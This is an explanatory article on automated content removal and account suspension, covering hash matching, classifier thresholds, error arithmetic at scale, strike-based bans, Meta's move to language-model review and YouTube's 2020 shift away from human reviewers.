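# Automated content removal and account suspension without human review

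## How platforms remove posts and close accounts without a human decision

Content moderation is how an online platform enforces its rules on what people may post. On large services such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, software does much of this work. It scans posts as they arrive, removes some within seconds and sometimes closes the account that posted them. Often no employee or contractor has looked at the post by the time the user gets the notice.

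A *solely automated decision* is a removal or suspension that takes effect before any person has judged the case, even if someone reviews it afterwards. The term applies whether or not the decision was right, and many solely automated decisions correctly remove spam.

### Detection, decision and complaint

A platform moderates a post in up to three steps (detection, decision and complaint handling) and can automate each one separately. First, a program flags the post or another user reports it. The platform then decides whether the post breaks a rule and what penalty to apply. If the person who posted it appeals, the platform either restores the post or account or confirms the penalty.

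A removal counts as solely automated when software makes the decision to remove, even if a person reported the post. It doesn't count if a program flags the post and a reviewer then decides to take it down. A later appeal to a person doesn't change the classification, because the post or account was already gone while the user waited.

European law distinguishes between detecting content and deciding to restrict it. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires a platform to send the user a *statement of reasons* for each restriction and to file a copy in a public database. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) explain in *Trading nuance for scale?* that the statement must disclose any automated means used to detect the content and any used to enforce the restriction. The platform sends the statement before any appeal, so it can't record who or what later hears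 one.

### One photograph, two methods

Software can judge a post by matching or by prediction, a distinction Papaevangelou and Votta take from earlier work by Robert Gorwa and colleagues. The two methods fail in different ways. Suppose a mother posts a photograph of her two-year-old standing naked in a paddling pool.

Matching compares an upload with a stored bank of files that someone has already judged to break a rule. For a photograph, the program shrinks the image to a small grey grid, notes where the grid gets lighter or darker, and records the result as a string of, say, 256 ones and zeros, called a digital fingerprint. Resizing the photograph or saving it again changes only a few digits, while the fingerprints of two unrelated photographs differ in about half their digits. The program counts the digits that differ between the new fingerprint and each one in the bank, and declares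 a match when the count falls below a set limit.

The mother took her photograph this morning, so the bank holds no copy and the picture stays up. Matching could still wrongly remove it if someone had added it to the bank by mistake after a stranger copied it from her page, or if the limit were loose enough for a different picture to count as a match. A fingerprint also carries no information about who is posting or why, so a news report that reuses a still from a terrorist video matches just as well as the propaganda does.

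Prediction needs no earlier copy because it relies on a *classifier*, a model that scores new content, or an account, for the likelihood that it breaks a rule. Engineers train the model on a large set of past images that reviewers have labelled as violating or harmless, adjusting it until its scores track those labels. When the mother uploads her photograph, the classifier returns, for instance, 0.97 for child nudity, though nobody has reviewed the picture. The score reflects the photograph's resemblance to images that reviewers marked as violations. The facts that make it innocent (she is the parent, it was a hot day, her followers are relatives) are mostly not visible in the image. A score of 0.97 can be read as 97 in 100 such pictures breaking the rule only if the engineers have checked the scores against outcomes on the kind of material that people actually upload.

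Platforms use matching mainly for material that is reposted unchanged, such as terrorist videos and copyrighted works. YouTube's Content ID is the best-known copyright system. Papaevangelou and Votta describe a mix of automation and human review for hateful or toxic speech, where every post may be worded differently.

### What the threshold does

Platforms decide what action follows from a classifier's score, usually by dividing scores into three bands. The system removes high-scoring posts immediately, sends middle-scoring posts to a reviewer, and leaves low-scoring posts up unless somebody reports them. The *threshold* is the score above which the system acts by itself.

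With a threshold of 0.95, the platform removes the paddling-pool photograph immediately, whereas at 0.98 the photograph waits for a reviewer, who will probably recognize that it is harmless. A higher threshold spares more harmless posts but leaves more violations up for a while. The company's staff choose the threshold and can set a different one for each rule, accepting more wrongful removals for child exploitation than for insults. A platform that cuts its reviewers has to narrow the range of scores that sends a post to human review, or automate that review.

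Three measures describe how a given setting performs. *Precision* is the share of removed items that did break the rules. *Recall* is the share of rule-breaking items that the system removes. The *false-positive rate* is the share of rule-abiding items that the system removes. If 20 of 1,000 posts break a rule, and a system removes 25 posts, including 15 of those 20, its precision is 15 out of 25 (60%), its recall is 15 out of 20 (75%), and its false-positive rate is 10 out of 980 (about 1%). A company and a critic could therefore both describe this system accurately, the company by reporting that it wrongly removes about 1% of acceptable posts and the critic by replying that 40% of its removals are wrong.

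Published figures can lead readers to confuse precision with the false-positive rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) state that Meta incorrectly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, and call this figure "global enforcement precision". Precision is the share of removals that were correct. Meta instead divided mistaken removals by all content, which is close to a false-positive rate and doesn't show what share of its removals were mistakes.

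### Language models in the reviewer's chair

Until recently, most of the models doing this work were narrow classifiers, each trained to detect a particular kind of violation. Meta is now moving to large language models, the type of system behind chatbots. An operator can give such a model a rule and a post and ask whether the post breaks the rule. When the rule changes, the operator can edit the instructions, whereas an older classifier would need new labelled examples and retraining. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta had begun testing such tools.

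The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that by June language models had replaced roughly half of Meta's requests for human review, and that the company planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder dates the replacement to 2025. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), citing the same report, dates it to 2026, which fits better with Bloomberg's March account of recent tests.

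That figure counts requests for human review, which suggests that the language models are taking over cases in the middle band, which Meta used to consider too uncertain for software alone. A post that once went from a classifier to a person can now go from a classifier to a second model. If the second model orders the removal, the whole decision is automated, though it may still look like a two-stage review from outside.

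Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts told the New York Times that the company's new models make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026). Both figures come from Meta's own tests and only compare the models with human staff. The human error rate is not stated, so the models' error rate could be very good or fairly poor. The Decoder adds that the models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, so they could well repeat mistakes that reviewers made consistently.

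Older software is still in use. The Arabic news site عرب 48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), relaying interviews that Meta employees gave to the Guardian, describes a combination of language models and older algorithms that filter and classify content. In Meta's defence, Roberts said that older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about. Complaints about bans in 2026 may therefore concern older tools rather than language models.

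### Two routes to losing an account

A platform needs rules for when post removals lead to an account closure. The fullest recent description of Meta's rules is the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, published in June 2026. The Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions, and this was its first case about a permanent closure. Meta had closed an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after the account posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board upheld the closure but raised concerns about due process in Meta's wider system.

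Platforms close some accounts for accumulating *strikes*, which are recorded violations that count towards penalties on the account. Meta generally gives no strike for a post more than 90 days old, or more than four years old if the violation is severe. A first strike usually brings a warning, and further strikes bring increasing restrictions. Each strike expires after a year. Meta keeps separate thresholds for standard and severe strikes and closes accounts "at scale" when they reach either one. Its public explanations of the intermediate penalties conflict. The Board found one page that lists a 30-day ban on creating content at five strikes and another that lists it at ten.

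The other route allows Meta to close an account at once for a single violation that it considers egregious. Meta's examples include child sexual exploitation material, genuine threats of violence, dealing in high-risk drugs, and human exploitation. Meta told the Board that it assesses such accounts case by case, on factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". In the journalist's case, people made the decision after she complained to Meta employees she knew. But the Board evidently does not assume that people always decide, because it warns in its guidance on appeals of the serious consequences of "any error in automated decision-making" on this route.

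Facebook's strike system includes suspensions of increasing length. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules and only bars them from broadcasting live for a set time. The next penalty is permanent closure. Only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, and many of those never do. The account in the June case had received ten live-broadcast bans, seven of them for 30 days, and none had stopped it from publishing ordinary posts.

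The penalty for the mother who posted the paddling-pool photograph depends on which rule the software applies. If it treats the picture as ordinary nudity, she loses the post and may get a strike that expires after a year, but if it treats the picture as child sexual exploitation, she can lose her account that day, without a warning or lesser penalty first.

### Why platforms automate

The first reason usually given for acting without human review is volume. Meta counts hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a single quarter. Reviewing only one hundred billion of them over ninety days, at ten seconds each, would take about 386,000 people working eight hours a day without a day off, which is more than any company will hire. This is a reason to automate detection. Reviewers would then have to decide only the posts that detection flagged, which are far fewer,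 and how many of those a company sends to people is partly a question of money.

Speed is a better argument for automating the decision itself. A fraudulent advertisement or a video of an attack does most of its harm early, and any wait for review lets it spread. Across 439 million statements of reasons from eight large platforms, Papaevangelou and Votta found a strong correlation between automation and faster action. This does not show how much of the speed comes from automation, since platforms probably automate the easier cases. The need for speed also justifies only acting before a person reviews the case, and a person can still review it the next day.

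Automation also reduces how many images of violence and abuse reviewers have to look at during their shifts. Meta lists "repetitive reviews of graphic content" among the tasks better suited to technology. This argument is strongest for matching, because a person has already judged the file and nobody benefits from having another person watch it.

Companies mention cost less often in their statements. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times put Meta's expected savings in the billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the motive and cites quality.

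### Meta's shift of March 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. It reported that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It also said the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. Meta calls its goal "AI-first enforcement" in a companion page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), and promises to switch only when a model has consistently beaten the existing systems in all of the company's tests.

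Sources differ on whether Meta also moved appeals to AI. The Next Web, drawing on the New York Times, reported in July that Meta had said in March it would give AI more power to handle them. Meta's announcement says people will keep "a key role" in appeals against account closures, and the companion page says expert teams make the final decision on those appeals. Neither says that AI will get more power over appeals. 凤凰网科技 also reported that human reviewers usually handle users' appeals.

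Meta's commitment applies to closed accounts, and neither page promises that a person will review an appeal against the removal of a single post. The phrase "final decision" would also allow software to screen appeals before any person sees them. Many banned users believe that no person ever read their appeal.

The change seems to be happening faster than "over the next few years" suggests. In late November, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reported on the Guardian's interviews with Meta employees, who said that review teams were at two-thirds or half of their former size and that wronged users now found it harder to get a mistake fixed. Meta rejected that account and repeated its figures of 13% and 10%. The extent of the cuts is uncertain because the employees are anonymous and Meta has published no headcount alongside its replies.

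*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three authors at Meta, makes a stronger claim about the extent of automation. It states that automated systems decide "essentially every eligible item" within a defined scope of moderation, except where the law requires human review or oversight, and that people have moved from deciding cases to measuring how well the systems decide. The paper offers no data for this, and the sentence names no platform. The claim also depends heavily on what counts as eligible. It is useful as a sign of how some people at Meta now describe normal practice, but not as a measurement of how much moderation is automated.

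### Three complaints under one name

People who say that a platform wrongly removed their post may mean quite different things, and the photograph can illustrate all of them.

The mother may say that the platform misapplied its rule. The rule forbids sexual images of children, and her picture is not one. This is a *wrongful removal*, one that the platform's own rules, correctly applied, did not call for.

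She may instead say that the rule is bad. Suppose the platform forbids all images of naked children, however innocent, because it would rather remove some family photos than host material that abusers collect. Her photograph breaks that rule, so the software worked as intended, an honest appeal would fail, and her complaint is with the people who wrote the policy.

The platform may instead have misread the law and blocked the photograph as illegal in a country where it is lawful. A court can overrule the company's reading of the statute. Platforms also automate these restrictions. Meta reports over 27 million restrictions under local law in the second half of 2025, down from over 35 million in the first half, and attributes the fall to a slight reduction in automated blocking in Indonesia.

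Platforms' accuracy figures normally measure only whether a rule was misapplied. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly define "wrong" and "correct" by the platform's own fixed standard. Even misapplied rules can be hard for a platform to detect. They point out that if the automated system, the second reviewer and the auditor all misread a rule in the same way, the audit will overstate precision and too few appeals will succeed. For example, if Meta's past reviewers habitually mistook paddling-pool pictures for something worse, a language model trained on their decisions could do the same, and an auditor with the same training might mark its removals as correct.

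## The arithmetic of error at scale

Software that very rarely mistakes a harmless post for a violation can still remove hundreds of thousands of harmless posts, because they vastly outnumber violations. In a hypothetical example, people upload 1 billion posts to a platform, and 0.1% of them, or 1 million, break a rule. Software with 90% recall removes 900,000 of the violations and misses 100,000.

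If moderation software screens 999 million posts that break no rule and has a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it wrongly removes one in 2,000 of them, or about 500,000. If it also correctly removes 900,000 posts that do break a rule, it removes about 1.4 million in all, and its precision, the share of removals that are correct, is 64%. With the same number of correct removals, lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01% would reduce wrongful removals to about 100,000 and raise precision to 90%. Reaching 99% precision would require no more than about 9,000 wrongful removals, or one for every 110,000 posts that break no rule.

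Precision also depends on how common violations are. The last row of the table applies the software from the first row to a rule that people break a tenth as often.

| Posts that break the rule | False-positive rate | Correct removals | Wrongful removals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 900,000 | 499,500 | 64% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 900,000 | 99,900 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 90,000 | 499,950 | 15% |

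In the last row, 85% of removals are wrong, even though a harmless post is just as likely to be removed as in the first row. A platform therefore can't assume that the precision measured for one rule, language or country holds for another.

The 0.1% in the example is close to some published figures. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, violent and graphic content made up 0.06% to 0.07% of Facebook content at the end of 2024 and 0.09% in early 2025. These are shares of what people see. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) quotes Facebook's explanation that it labels a sample of content "seen on Facebook". This leaves out violations that the software removes before anyone views them, so the share among uploads could be higher. The precision that Meta reports in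 its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, is close to the figure in the second row.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, hides most of this. In the first row of the table, the software is right about 99.94% of posts, but software that removed nothing would be right about 99.9%. Wei and colleagues demonstrated the problem on real text with a filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. They ran it over 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, compared with about 94% for removing nothing, but it caught only 33% of the toxic comments, and 42% of the comments it removed were not toxic.

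### Choosing the threshold

Where a company should set its threshold depends on how harmful it considers each kind of error. Cw is the harm it assigns to a wrongful removal, and Cm is the harm it assigns to a miss.

Suppose a post has probability p of breaking the rule. If the platform removes it, there is a probability of 1 − p that the post was harmless, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − p)Cw. If the platform leaves it up, the expected cost is pCm. Removal is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)Cw is less than pCm. Adding pCw to both sides gives Cw < p(Cw + Cm), and so the platform should remove the post when

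p > Cw/(Cw + Cm).

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) sets out this derivation for classifiers in general, and *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gave the same rule earlier. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. A threshold of 0.95 makes sense only if a wrongful removal is 19 times as bad as a miss, and 0.98 only if 49 times as bad. Any choice of threshold implies such a ratio, even if the staff who make it have never discussed one.

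Following the rule can also mean removing posts that are probably harmless. If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold is 0.1, and nine in ten posts with that score are harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

All of this assumes that p is a true probability. Ling and Sheng warn that some classifiers rank cases well but estimate probabilities poorly, and the errors are large when violations are rare. Engineers sometimes train a classifier on half violations and half harmless posts so that it has enough violations to learn from. Wei and colleagues trained one of their classifiers this way. A score of 0.97 from such a classifier would be correct if half of all uploads broke the rule.

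Elkan shows how to correct a probability when violations are rarer in use than in training. If a classifier was trained on equal numbers of violations and harmless posts, a score of 0.97 means odds of about 32 to 1 that a post is a violation. On a platform where harmless posts outnumber violations by 999 to 1, the odds become 32 to 999, a probability of about 3%. The photograph of the child in the paddling pool, which scored 0.97, would then be 97% likely to be harmless. A post would need a score of about 0.99995 to have a 95% probability of being a violation. The correction assumes that both violations and harmless posts on the platform resemble those in the training set, which is doubtful when users change their habits and slang.

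A platform can check whether its classifier's scores can be treated as probabilities by comparing precision with the removal threshold. Every removed post scored above the threshold, so if the scores are accurate, precision can't be lower than the threshold. If a platform removes posts that score above 0.95 and finds a precision of 64%, its classifier's scores are far too high.

### When there are too few reviewers

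Besides removing a post or leaving it up, most platforms can send it to a human reviewer. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models how a platform should use this option. If nobody reviews a post, the platform bears the smaller of two expected costs, (1 − p)Cw for removing it or pCm for leaving it up. A reviewer who judges the post correctly saves the platform that cost, so review is worth most on borderline posts. Platforms have to ration it because they have far more posts than reviewers can check. The paper cites 2023 Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month.

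An example with invented numbers shows where the middle band comes from. Suppose a wrongful removal counts as a loss of 4, a miss as 1 and a human review as 0.2, and reviewers are always right. If the probability that a post breaks the rules is above 0.95, removing it without review has an expected loss below 0.2, which is less than the loss from reviewing it. If the probability is below 0.2, leaving the post up without review also has an expected loss below 0.2. Posts with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.95 go to a human reviewer.

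Without reviewers, the platform must use a single threshold. If a wrongful removal counts four times as much as a missed violation, that threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Reviewers would have checked posts with a violation probability between 0.2 and 0.95. The software now removes the ones above 0.8 and leaves up the others. It removes 100,000 posts with a probability of 0.9, including 10,000 harmless ones, and leaves up 100,000 posts with a probability of 0.5, including 50,000 violations. Both kinds of error increase, even though the classifier and the weight the company gives each error haven't changed.

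A partial shortage of reviewers has a similar effect. Lykouris and Weng criticize platforms for using fixed bands when the numbers of posts and available reviewers vary. On a busy day, a fixed band fills the queue with posts that stay up while they wait. On a quiet day, it leaves reviewers idle while the software makes mistakes they could have caught. They propose sending a post to review only when the expected benefit outweighs the delay to other posts, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. Their model also accounts for training, since the classifier cannot learn from a post that no one reviews. A platform that narrows the middle band saves labour now but becomes less able to discover where the software goes wrong.

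Meta lowered a threshold in this way after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision of December 2023, Meta reduced the score at which a classifier removed violent and graphic content from Israel and Gaza. This made the classifier less likely to miss violating content, including where Meta was short of reviewers, but more likely to remove content wrongly. In November the software removed an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, outside a hospital in Gaza City. The user appealed, and Meta's system automatically rejected the appeal, again because its classifiers gave the video a high score for breaking the rule. After the Board took the case, Meta conceded that it should not have removed the video and restored it behind a warning screen. The lower threshold was supposed to be temporary, but Meta had not reversed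 it by 11 December. YouTube had faced a similar choice in 2020, when it sent its reviewers home.

In 2025 Meta raised its thresholds for enforcement. Meta claims in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States while violations stayed about as common in most areas. Violent content increased, which Meta attributed partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes and partly to people sharing more of it, according to Engadget. Meta had also announced in January that it would allow more speech, so its figures can't show how much of either change came from the higher thresholds.

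### Child-abuse rules

Missed violations and wrongful removals are both more harmful when the rule concerns child sexual exploitation. A missed violation can leave a record of a real child's abuse in circulation. A wrongful removal is also far worse than usual, because the platform may close the account at once and the user is accused of a serious crime.

These two pressures move the threshold in opposite directions. With the invented costs of 4 for a wrongful removal and 1 for a miss, the threshold was 0.8. If only a miss becomes 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to 4/104, or just under 0.04, and the platform should remove pictures that are 96% likely to be innocent. If a wrongful removal also becomes 100 times as bad, the threshold returns to 0.8. Elkan points out that multiplying every cost by the same positive number changes no decision, so the seriousness of the subject justifies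 a lower threshold only if it makes a miss worse relative to a wrongful removal.

The value of a human check does change. At costs of 400 and 100, with a review still costing 0.2, the platform should send a case to a person whenever the probability is between 0.002 and 0.9995, which covers almost every case the software scores as at all suspicious.

The platform can also use different thresholds for different actions. A low threshold is reasonable for hiding the paddling-pool photograph for an hour while a reviewer looks at it, because this does the mother very little harm. Closing her account would harm her a great deal, so it needs a much higher threshold. If a single score triggers both actions, the threshold will probably be wrong for one of them.

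### From wrongful strikes to closed accounts

So far the errors have been separate posts. Where strikes accumulate, small error rates per post can cost people their accounts.

Suppose a platform has a false-positive rate of 0.05%, issues a strike for every removal, and closes accounts that get five strikes within a year. Users who each publish 2,000 harmless posts a year will get an average of one wrongful strike. If each post carries the same small, independent risk, the number of strikes per user follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. About 37% of these users get no strike, another 37% get one, and 0.37% get five or more. Among 10 million such users, about 37,000 would lose their accounts in a year without having broken any rules.

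The number of wrongful bans depends heavily on the average number of wrongful strikes per user. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, these users would average 0.2 wrongful strikes a year, and only about 23 of the 10 million would reach five. Cutting the error rate to a fifth therefore cuts wrongful bans by a factor of about 1,600. Posting volume matters just as much. At the original error rate, 10 million people who each post 200 times a year would average fewer than one wrongful ban a year among them. Wrongful bans of this kind would fall almost entirely on people who post a lot, such as shopkeepers, campaigners and local news pages. At the original error rate and posting volume, someone who already has four deserved strikes has a 63% chance of getting a wrongful fifth within the year.

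Assuming that errors are independent understates the number of wrongful bans. A classifier that misclassifies one post about breastfeeding, or one joke in a particular dialect, will probably misclassify the next one too, and the same people keep posting them. Suppose a tenth of the 10 million users receive wrongful strikes at three times the average rate, and the others at less than the average rate, so that the total number of wrongful removals stays the same. About 196,000 users then reach five strikes, more than five times as many as before. The platform's false-positive rate and precision would be the same in both cases, so neither could be used to detect the extra bans.

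During the war in Gaza, Meta used matching banks to remove copies of videos that its specialist teams had judged to be violations. It withheld the usual strikes for these removals because it was concerned that people would face restrictions or suspensions. The Oversight Board agreed that this reduced the harm from mistakes, although the removed posts stayed down.

A single violation of the most serious rules can be enough to close an account. The 10 million users in the example publish 20 billion posts a year. If the software that enforces these rules wrongly flags one post in a million, it closes up to 20,000 accounts a year by mistake.

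### One wrong entry, many removals

A reviewer's mistake about a post usually affects one person, and another reviewer who sees a copy may well decide differently. A wrong entry in a matching bank affects every copy in the same way for as long as it stays there.

The best-documented case is the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that parodied the crest of the national police. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it because a reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a bank of material about criminal organizations. Three people had viewed the post and no one had reported it. The software can check old posts as well as new uploads against a bank, so a mistake made in 2022 could remove a post from 2020.

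The same entry removed other copies of the cartoon. Users appealed 215 of those removals and won 210, or 98%. The Colombian user's own appeal failed. Meta said the cartoon broke a different rule, against violence and incitement, and later admitted that both decisions were wrong. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the entry in the bank, where it continued to trigger removals.

Two safeguards had failed by then. Meta says that two reviewers must agree before an image enters this kind of bank. If each errs independently on one image in 100, both will be wrong about only one in 10,000. But a picture that misleads one reviewer can easily mislead another with the same training, as a cartoon of a violent gang in uniform might. The second safeguard alerted Meta's engineers when the cartoon drew an unusual number of removals and successful appeals. A month later, when the Board raised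 the case, the cartoon was still in the bank.

Meta told the Board how many posts the entry had removed but barred it from publishing the number, saying it did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The Board called the number significant and the effect "extremely disproportionate". After the Board selected the case, Meta reversed all the remaining removals and the resulting strikes.

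Meta's objection has some force, since one bad entry is weak evidence about a whole bank. But a bank can be almost entirely correct and still wrongly remove many posts. Suppose ten of a bank's 100,000 images are there by mistake, so that 99.99% of the entries are correct. If nine of the ten match five posts each and the tenth is a popular cartoon with 50,000 copies, the bank wrongly removes 50,045 posts. The harm depends mostly on how widely people share the few wrong images, so the percentage of correct entries is a poor guide to it. The Board asked Meta to publish how often it banks images by mistake under each rule. In Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, updated in 2023, the company declined because such figures would be incomplete without context, though it described plans to pause banked items that attract successful appeals.

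Some banks also serve more than one company. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, noted in its comment on the case (CDT 2022) that Meta takes part in a shared database of fingerprints run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. The cartoon was probably only in Meta's own bank, but a similar mistake in a shared database could affect several platforms.

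### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

In the cartoon case, every removal that rested on the mistaken entry was wrong, and 98% is the share of appeals in which reviewers noticed the mistake. The gap between an overturn rate and an error rate is usually much larger, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of the people whose posts were removed.

A platform's overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, depends on who appeals as well as on how many removals are wrongful. Suppose a platform removes 1 million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly, for an error rate of 10%, and decides every appeal correctly. If 20% of the wronged users appeal and 2% of the others do, the platform receives 20,000 valid appeals and 18,000 invalid ones, and its overturn rate is 53%. If both groups appeal equally often, the overturn rate is 10%. If 1% of the wronged users appeal and 5% of the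 others do, it is about 2%.

Agarwal and colleagues cite a European Commission review which found that users contested roughly 165 million moderation decisions over two years through the platforms' own complaint systems, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them, or close to 50 million. Nobody knows how the uncontested decisions would have fared, so the 30% rate can't be applied to all moderation decisions.

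Not every reversal corrects an error. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that the company restores content when it was removed incorrectly "or when circumstances change", and that some restorations happen without an appeal. Estimating an error rate requires a random sample of removals. Meta measures precision by having people label samples, sometimes using two labellers and a third to settle disagreements, and acknowledges that labellers also make mistakes.

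### The reversal bound

Appeals can still establish a minimum. If a platform reverses R removals on appeal, and at most a share e of those reversals were not real errors, then the number of wrongful removals is at least

(1 − e)R.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the number of genuine reversals on appeal is a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. Each genuine reversal identifies one wrongful removal, and those that no one appealed can only add to the total. The minimum holds no matter who appealed or why, though it will be far below the true number if only confident users with time to spare complain.

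Their illustration uses made-up figures to compare this minimum with a target. A platform removes 1 million posts and has declared an error budget of 3%, or at most 30,000 wrongful removals. It then reverses 47,000 removals on appeal, or 4.7%. If every reversal corrected a real error, the platform has missed its target. If 10% of them did not, at least 42,300 removals were wrongful, and it has still missed. To claim that it met the target, the platform would have to argue that e, the share of reversals that did not correct a real error, was at least 1 − 30,000/47,000, or about 36.2%.

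The platform would not have to wait for all the appeals, because a partial count of reversals is also a minimum. In the illustration, the count passes 30,000 after about 64% of the eventual reversals. For a worse system with 150,000 eventual reversals, it would pass 30,000 after 20%.

The method's weakness is that a platform can do very badly without exceeding its budget. In the first example of this section, 499,500 of about 1.4 million removals were wrongful, or 36%. If one wronged user in ten appeals and wins, the platform reverses about 50,000 removals, or 3.6%, and would appear to meet a lax budget of 10%. In the cartoon case, the bound gives at least 210 wrongful removals, and the true number included all the removals that Meta later reversed.

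The bound also depends on several assumptions about how the platform keeps its records and decides appeals:

- Every reversal has to concern one of the removals in the count. A platform that divides the reversals it made in March by the removals it made in March gets this wrong, because some of those reversals concern posts removed in February. Bulk restorations after a classifier fault can also end up in the same log as appeals. Agarwal and colleagues think a mismatch of this kind is the likeliest reason for an apparent breach and should be checked first.
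- Each wrongful removal may count only once, however many times the user complained.
- The second review must apply the same rule and standard to the same evidence. If the user supplies new context, the policy changes in the meantime, or the platform restores posts whenever it is in doubt, then a reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong.
- Reviewers must mostly be right when they grant appeals. The share e allows for some mistakes and some goodwill restorations. Appeals that they wrongly refuse only make the minimum lower.
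- The company must have fixed the budget in advance, for this particular set of removals. If 3% was a long-run aim, then 4.7% shows one bad batch and perhaps nothing more.

Even when all of these hold, the company controls much of what goes into the calculation. It can lower R by refusing more appeals, without correcting any mistakes. It can also limit which removals users may appeal. If users could appeal only 25,000 of the million removals, reversals could never exceed 2.5%, and the company would stay within a 3% budget however many removals were wrong.

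Agarwal and colleagues say their first version didn't work. It replaced the declared target with the results of an audit, and raised an alarm when reversals exceeded the highest number of errors the audit allowed for. If moderation gets worse and the audit measures that correctly, the audit's upper limit rises along with the errors, and reversals stay below it. An alarm would mostly indicate that the audit or the records were faulty. The comparison needs a number that doesn't change with the results. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how accurate their automated systems were, but doesn't require them to declare a target beforehand.

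## What happened when reviewers were sent home in 2020

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, Facebook sent its content reviewers home, and YouTube and Twitter cut the number of people working in their offices. All three companies said software would take over some of the reviewers' work. Researchers call this kind of event a natural experiment because something outside the companies' control changed one part of the system at a known date, which lets researchers compare the results before and after. YouTube and Facebook published quarterly figures that cover the change.

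Platforms lost many of their reviewers, but not all. Facebook (2020) told a UK parliamentary committee in a letter of 14 May that about 35,000 people worked on safety and security, around half of them reviewing content, and that it had been short of reviewers since mid-March. By the time of the letter, most reviewers could work from home. The pandemic put some of YouTube's team of about 10,000 "offline", according to a Financial Times report by Alex Barker and Hannah Murphy quoted in the blog post *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020).

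Facebook and YouTube warned of different mistakes. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the company might be "a little less effective" for a while (Michigan Public, 2020), which sounds like a warning about missed violations. YouTube warned in its March announcement that its systems would start removing some videos without human review, and that some of those videos might not break any rules.

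YouTube also promised not to issue strikes for these removals unless it had high confidence that the video broke a rule. Users could still appeal, but would wait longer for an answer. Twitter similarly said it would use automation for "a wide range of actions", according to its press release on Zawya, but would not permanently suspend any account based solely on its automated systems. Social Media Today quotes the same promise and Twitter's explanation that its systems can lack the context that its staff bring and so make mistakes. The promise still allowed Twitter to remove tweets automatically and, apparently, to suspend accounts temporarily.

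### YouTube's wider net

YouTube explained its reasoning that August in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). Normally, software flags a video and a reviewer decides what to do with it. Each quarter, reviewers clear millions of flagged videos that break no rule. With few reviewers available, YouTube let the software remove more videos by itself, knowing that some would be harmless. Limiting removals to what reviewers had time to check would have kept accuracy high but left more violations online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube accepted lower accuracy. Under the threshold rule, it was treating a missed violation as a worse error than a wrongful removal.

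| YouTube videos | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Reinstated after appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Appeal rate (appeals per removal) | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Overturn rate | 25% | 49% |
| Reinstatements per removal | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The exact appeal counts come from MyJoyOnline (2020), and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* (2020) gives the reinstatements. Sources disagree about removals in the first quarter. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) gives 6.1 million, citing YouTube's enforcement report, while TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million. But YouTube also says in a blog post that removals more than doubled, which fits the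 lower figure. Using that figure would make little difference to the rates, giving a first-quarter appeal rate of 3.0%.

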